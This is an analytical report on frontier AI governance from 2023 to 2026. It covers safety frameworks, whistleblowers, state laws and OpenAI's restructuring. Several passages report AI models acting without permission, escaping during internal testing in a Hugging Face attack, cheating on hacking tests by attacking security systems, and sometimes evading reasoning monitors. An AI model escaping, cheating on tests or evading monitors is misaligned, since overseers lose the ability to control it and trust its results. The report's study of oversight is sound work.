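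These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may have to rely on weaker general laws. They also apply only to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, so an employee who goes to a journalist or a nonprofit does not get the same protection.

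That second limit became important in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The company told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Nobody has publicly established what they shared, so it is unclear whether they were exposing a danger or being careless with secrets. The signatories of the 2024 letter had wanted staff to be able to take concerns to an independent organization, but through a process the company had agreed to.

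In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. They were Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher and ally of Sutskever, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what information was involved. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive, and had angered managers by warning the board about poor security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

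A third case, in February 2026, is even harder to judge. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by KFGO, a radio station. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Companies must be able to enforce confidentiality and deal with misconduct. But when a company investigates its own critics and keeps the evidence private, other employees cannot tell whether it has punished dissent, and some will decide not to risk dissenting themselves.

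### Public resignations

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI employees who had worked on AGI safety remained by August 2024. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". The departures made news, but they also removed people who might have objected to later decisions.

More staff explained their resignations publicly in 2026, and for a wider range of reasons. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in a letter that "the world is in peril" without saying exactly why he was leaving. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT could lead it to manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In March Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics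 team, resigned over how the company handled its Pentagon deal, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September attracted far more attention. His post about it drew more than 115 million views within days. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as careful.

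Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He was therefore unlikely to be promoting the company by exaggerating the power of its technology, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His complaint was about what competition would eventually force the company to do, which a safety team's tests could not have disproved.

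He thought fear of rivals could become an excuse, and said the paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this kind of enmity makes a race less safe. Even if Anthropic's staff are right that they are more careful than their competitors, they could make the race more dangerous by acting on that belief.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Hubinger's percentage is an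 informed judgment about an unprecedented event, so it deserves less weight than his statement that his company does not yet have a plan. Both researchers wrote under their own names, which suggests that Anthropic gives its staff considerable freedom to criticize it.

### What dissent changed

Staff have had more success when many of them wanted the same thing. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed getting national governments to bid against one another for its technology. They dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting, according to the New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quotes. A former OpenAI adviser said Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the argument that the plan might start a war. Google's employees had similar influence over Project Maven in 2018, and OpenAI's staff brought Altman back by threatening to quit. That last case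 shows that staff can also use their power against the people responsible for the mission.

Individual critics won some changes to the rules on speaking out. OpenAI gave up its ban on criticism after Kokotajlo and others had risked losing their equity and journalists had obtained the documents. Public criticism did not bring back the Superalignment team or its promised compute. It also did not give safety leaders a secure budget or the right to stop a release.

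In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. Nolan reports that they did so partly in response to such concerns. The incidents had also alarmed executives, so it is hard to know how much the letter influenced the decision. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he favored voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for all AI companies. OpenAI had been training a new model, significantly more powerful than any it had released, since August 28.

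## Written safety frameworks and their revisions, 2023 to 2026

A safety framework is a developer's written rules for dangerous AI abilities. Through it, the developer promises a slowdown in advance, which is easier than promising one when it has a finished model to sell. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write such policies, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the nonprofit evaluator METR counted 12 companies that had published such a policy.

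### How a test leads to a decision

The developer first names an ability that could lead to disaster, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level at which that ability requires stronger safeguards or a halt, and tests its models for signs that they are approaching it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must have the safeguards ready before releasing it or, for the gravest dangers, before continuing development.

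The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help novices make known weapons. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

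OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for slower studies by experts. It then advises OpenAI's leaders on whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

| | Anthropic (May 2025) | OpenAI (since April 2025) | Google DeepMind (since September 2025) |
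|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research |
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | The chief executive or someone he designates | Google's internal councils |
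| Who can change the rules | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google |

In all three cases, people inside the company make the decision. OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group and can act without waiting for its advice, although the board's Safety and Security Committee can intervene. The 2023 version of the framework assigned testing to the Preparedness team, but it is now disputed whether that team still exists.

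### Anthropic's move to its third safety level

Anthropic modeled its policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Under the version in force in May 2025, a model needed AI Safety Level 3 protections if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it. Anthropic also had to apply these protections if it could not show that a model was below this threshold.

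That rule mattered for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as high. Both averages had a margin of 13 points either way. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would stay acceptable if a model raised scores by a factor of up to 2.8, and that a factor of five would add significant risk. Opus 4 was just under the lower figure, and Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the danger, as it had done for every earlier model.

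Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with Level 3 protections. Separate AI classifiers checked conversations for help with such weapons and blocked it. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These included limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, which would slow a thief copying the weights. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, raised volunteers' scores to 42%, and Anthropic released it at Level 2.

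The policy worked as intended here, because doubt led to more protection. But Anthropic had the safeguards ready on launch day, so it never had to choose between following its rules and releasing the model. Eight days earlier, it had also made the rules easier to meet by narrowing the Level 3 security standard to exclude theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Stopping a trusted insider is very hard, and a company can reasonably decide that it can't promise to, but it is less reassuring that Anthropic decided this just before the standard took effect.

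### Whether OpenAI halted work on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the response as a slowdown, which matches OpenAI's account that it stopped parts of the work and continued the rest.

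| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Some code execution, under tighter controls |
| August 7 | Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Astra work that met them |
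| August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra tasks | Some Astra training and testing |
| August 28 | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra, and not to the Critical finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also explains that the larger runs the company held back were for future versions of Astra. Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delays to research, and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

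Whether OpenAI kept its own rule depends on whether a suspicion or a formal designation triggers a halt. OpenAI suspected on August 7 that Astra was Critical but did not formally designate it as Critical until September 1, by which time it had new safeguards. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI only expects to reach Critical, and Astra got them. But the published safeguards cover only the High standard. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a revision on August 18 but released Astra under the old text on September 3, so the public had no Critical standard to check the new safeguards against.

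If OpenAI had treated doubt as Anthropic did in May 2025, it would have had to stop all development of Astra on August 7 unless it already had a Critical standard. It never reported stopping. Its response was serious but fell short of the halt an ordinary reader of the framework would have expected.

### What allowed the release

There was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. It scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra may have relied partly on memory of known flaws. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two others that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it escaped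 a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, and it gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary account.

To release Astra, OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, whether from malicious users or from the model acting without permission. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests written to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Because Astra still didn't refuse about one in 12 of these requests, OpenAI added classifiers and at first gave advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers.

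To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left open a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and can stop its actions, but its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Astra's result on the cheating test is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed that test around the Hugging Face attack, and a model that passes a test for a known failure can still fail in a new way.

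OpenAI set no figure for acceptable risk from either jailbreaks or unauthorized actions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 framework, had already argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. Astra's release supports this criticism. OpenAI published a good deal of evidence, but nobody outside the company could have worked out from the framework whether 91.5% was enough.

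### How OpenAI's rules changed in 2025

The first version of OpenAI's framework set a limit that looked stricter. OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and promised not to release any model whose risk was still above medium with safeguards in place. If the risk was still critical, OpenAI could not develop the model further. OpenAI measured the remaining risk by repeating its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place.

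In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels from its Preparedness Framework and called the repeat tests flawed. It had a point, because a protected model may score badly simply by refusing to answer, which doesn't show how it would respond to a skilled attacker. The new framework examines each safeguard separately. It also covers the danger of a model misbehaving inside OpenAI before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered this much better than the old text.

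Other changes narrowed the rules. OpenAI moved the risk of AI persuading people on a large scale from the framework to its other policies, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. It also gave less priority to safety drills. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework applied only to dangers OpenAI had named and could measure, so an unexpected danger might trigger no response. Fortune (2025) found safety experts split over the revision. Attention centered on a new clause about rivals.

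### Clauses that depend on rivals

Under this clause, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

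Anthropic had such a clause from the start, but it was narrow at first. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it widened the clause to cover cases where any developer crossed or was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

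The argument for these clauses is that a second dangerous model adds little risk once anyone can use the first. If a rival's chatbot already explains how to attack a power grid, OpenAI protects few people by making its own chatbot refuse. The clauses also fit the model by Askell and colleagues, in which a company benefits from being careful only if its rivals are likely to be careful too.

If several companies reason this way, the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI was at 8 when a rival released a Critical model with safeguards at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be the more careful of the two. A third company with the same clause could then lower its safeguards too. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the condition holds. It did not invoke the clause for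 Astra and based the release on its safeguards.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed a promise to pause training. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outgrew the company's safety procedures. In their commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the policy institute GovAI, called version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

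Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which get outside review. An appendix contains its commitments about competitors. According to Time magazine, Anthropic promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The promise does not apply if Anthropic is level with or behind a rival.

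Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". The race model partly supports him, because if the leader stops, the runner-up wins with whatever precautions it has chosen. A pause by one company therefore makes the world safer only if the next company is about as careful. Anthropic's staff tend to believe that the next company is less careful. But OpenAI's founders believed the same about Google in 2015, and no developer will stop if each trusts only itself.

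In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz regretted the substance of the change but welcomed Anthropic's honesty, because he thought it better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it later or quietly change it just before a release. He expected the company to make arguments it found reasonable and then decide that the benefits exceeded the risks. This is the more serious criticism, because Anthropic's competitors were always likely to keep going, and a promise to pause mattered most in that situation, where Anthropic has now withdrawn it.

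Six months later the two companies seemed to have switched positions. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic stated that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI announced its partial pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that the important thing is for companies to take enough time to reach a reasonable standard of safety, whether by choice or because they have to. Neither company's framework set that standard in advance. Anthropic had removed its promise to pause, and OpenAI had kept a halt rule but applied it loosely.

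### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. They checked each company's public disclosures against detailed criteria based on the promises. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was about 53%. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

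These scores measure only publicly visible conduct, so a company that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret, perhaps for good reasons, gets no credit. The public has almost no way to tell whether companies are keeping one of their most important promises, so the low scores don't prove that the 11 companies broke it.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified the abilities at which it would pause development. The criteria are demanding for a young field, but those two gaps made the Astra decision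 so hard to check.

### What three states now require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of this compulsory. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must also publish a safety report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

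The company still chooses its own thresholds. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But a false statement about compliance is now illegal, so the exact wording of a framework matters more than it did in 2023.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model with High hacking abilities without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's safety framework required. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that can also act on their own for long periods. The framework mentions such autonomy when it explains the danger but not in the requirement itself, so both readings are possible.

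Companies have also begun to put their commitments under the law in separate documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework for California in December 2025, and OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers the European Union's rules. The framework states that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework will continue to cover practices that go beyond the law. A company could argue that only the legal document binds it. A promise to halt that appears only in the voluntary document would then be no more enforceable than before.

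New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law is closer to California's and relies on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

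Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that this is the first such requirement in any state.

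## OpenAI's restructuring and its nonprofit's remaining powers, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's chief executive can rewrite its safety framework, and the staff who advise him on it work for him. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit is above him, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can block a release. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pushed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge of safety and of appointing directors, and their agreements with OpenAI in October 2025 set out what the nonprofit can still do.

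### The plan to end nonprofit control

When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By the end of 2024, large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. OpenAI (2024) wrote that investors would supply money on this scale only for ordinary shares in a more conventional company. It planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. In return, the nonprofit would receive shares, and it would fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

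OpenAI also complained that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. The founders had designed it that way, and in November 2023 the directors had dismissed Altman despite the risk to investors. According to *Obsolete*, investors balked at nonprofit control after the dismissal.

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, was among the former employees who objected to the plan. He worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the company too much room to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Such a nonprofit could do a great deal for medicine and still have no say in whether OpenAI released a dangerous model.

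In April 2025, lawyers, former OpenAI employees and other critics published an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", which argued that the plan was illegal and asked the two attorneys general to intervene (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The same month, nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

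### Why OpenAI changed the plan

The attorneys general of Delaware and California mattered because almost nobody else could defend the nonprofit's purpose in court. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. She worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

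On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, credited civic leaders and talks with both states for the decision. OpenAI may also have wanted to guard against a takeover. In February, the Financial Times had reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. Voting rights that can protect a mission also protect the existing directors from a hostile buyer.

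OpenAI still dropped the profit cap. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This argument is only partly convincing, because a high cap costs investors little if competition keeps profits ordinary. The cap matters most if Altman's forecast is wrong and one company does dominate.

The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a PBC.

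### The terms of the California memorandum

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a short contract between the state and the nonprofit. Neither side can end it alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. Delaware obtained very similar commitments. These are the main terms:

- Only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. It has these powers for as long as it keeps its special voting shares, known as Class N. The Foundation's board decides whether ever to give them up.
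- On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The SSC is a committee of the Foundation. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
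- The SSC's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but can attend its board meetings and see its directors' papers. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, create new shares that can vote for directors.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a significant cut in its own voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state.
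- OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It must also give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

These terms are much stronger than ordinary PBC law. OpenAI Group's directors have no competing interests to balance when they decide a safety question, and a public official can take OpenAI to court for breaking the agreement.

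However, the memorandum does not define what counts as a safety question. Suppose the directors are deciding whether to release a model three months early to beat a rival. They cannot consider the extra revenue if they treat this as a safety decision, but they must give investors' interests some weight if they treat it as a decision about the product schedule. The SSC's powers are also hard for outsiders to check, because OpenAI has not published the two documents that those powers are based on, a board resolution from September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the company.

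Stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by some of the open letter's organizers. Removal against the Foundation's wishes was unlikely at first, because the Foundation held 26% of the shares and about 90% of the other shares would have had to favor it. New share sales weaken this protection by diluting the Foundation's stake. If the stake falls to 22%, roughly 86% of the other shares would be enough. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

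### What the nonprofit gained and gave up

Not For Private Gain compared the three structures and judged the resulting structure contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the first plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | On safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the company | Only a minority stockholder's rights | Appoints directors; can block on safety |
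| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The nonprofit lost control over AGI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialize it. The new agreement with Microsoft removed that exclusion. The 2018 charter's assist clause survived because OpenAI Group has to publish the charter and follow its principles. But Not For Private Gain doubts that the clause is legally binding, because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

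The nonprofit's new financial stake is better for the public if OpenAI has ordinary success, and probably worse if it has extraordinary success. OpenAI had created its cap on investors' returns for the second case. It has never disclosed the total its capped investors could have earned, but suppose they would have reached their caps once the company had paid out $1 trillion. If it paid out exactly that much, a 2% stake would give the nonprofit $20 billion and a 26% stake $260 billion. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get about $9 trillion under the old rules and $2.6 trillion from a 26% stake.

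A warrant makes up some of the difference by entitling the Foundation to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take average growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain fears that the warrant could tempt the SSC to favor speed over caution. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so a rushed launch would increase the payout only if it made the company more valuable in the long run.

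The ordinary shares create a more immediate conflict. The Foundation's equity was worth about $140 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If the SSC halted a model and OpenAI's value fell by 5%, the Foundation would lose $7 billion on paper, far more than the roughly $41 million it gave away in 2025.

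### Musk v. Altman

Musk tried to get a court to undo the change. He sued in 2024, arguing that he had given money to a charity and that Altman and Greg Brockman had wrongly turned it into a business that enriched them and its investors. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, under his own control, and was now running a competitor. The founders' emails from 2017 support the claim that he wanted control. OpenAI says less than a third of the $137 million it raised in cash donations came from Musk, which puts his share below $46 million.

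The spring 2026 trial produced evidence about the nonprofit's current work as well as Altman's dismissal. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. It had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and he said nobody had resisted. Taylor testified that OpenAI Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he was partly describing its staff. But it is an odd description for the Foundation's chair to give, since the Foundation is supposed to oversee the company's safety decisions.

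Musk lost in May because he sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to its donors or misused a charity. The attorneys general have not settled it either. California promised only that it would not object to the restructuring, provided OpenAI had given it accurate and complete information, and the state kept its rights in any other case.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

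By July 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, all of whom except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. Another advantage is that directors who sit on both boards see the company's plans directly, whereas the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that he kept them poorly informed.

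But it weakens the Foundation's main power, which is to replace the company's directors. The Foundation has had 11 directors since September 2026, and only two of them are not on the company's board. A majority of six would therefore include at least four company directors, who would have to vote to remove someone from their own board, perhaps over a decision they had supported.

Several directors also have business interests connected to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six among the ten who were serving before September:

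- Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which both buy OpenAI's products.

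The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which a campaign published a year after the restructuring, adds evidence from Musk's lawsuit. It puts Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion in total, including about $1.7 billion in Helion. It also describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras.

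The campaign calls this a pattern of self-dealing, but a stake in a supplier does not prove that OpenAI overpaid or bought the wrong product. Some of the ties are also more worrying for safety than others. A bank that uses OpenAI's models has good reason to want them reliable. An investor in chips or power plants gains when OpenAI trains more and larger models, so a director with such a stake could lose money if the company slowed down.

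The memorandum requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. An independent director may not work for the company or have interests that could compromise their judgment, but the board itself decides which interests could do so. Altman is the only executive on the board, so OpenAI can meet the requirement if the directors judge one another's interests leniently.

### The Safety and Security Committee in practice

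Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the Foundation uses its powers. *Public Good or Private Gain?*, by the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026), concludes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all resolve tensions in favor of financial interest, whatever their structure. The testimony counts against that sweeping conclusion, because the two delays suggest that OpenAI has sometimes put caution ahead of an earlier launch. But OpenAI has not said which models were delayed, for how long or what the delays cost, so they may have been small exceptions.

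The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in this kind of oversight. The power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's models escaped during internal testing. The SSC also oversees development, but it can act on a danger only if someone tells it about the danger. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs. The committee's members are part-time directors, and as of September there was no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not yet appointed a chief executive.

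On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He kept a government advisory post but agreed to stay out of all its work on OpenAI and on model evaluations. He is a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, so his formal duty is only to the Foundation.

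Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he called these figures subjective. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behavior they can verify. When California sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack in November, it quoted his warning in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

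His appointment gives the committee expertise to question the company's technical claims, though he has only one vote. The SSC can block a release without the rest of the Foundation's board, so he has more influence on the committee than he would in a vote to replace the company's directors.

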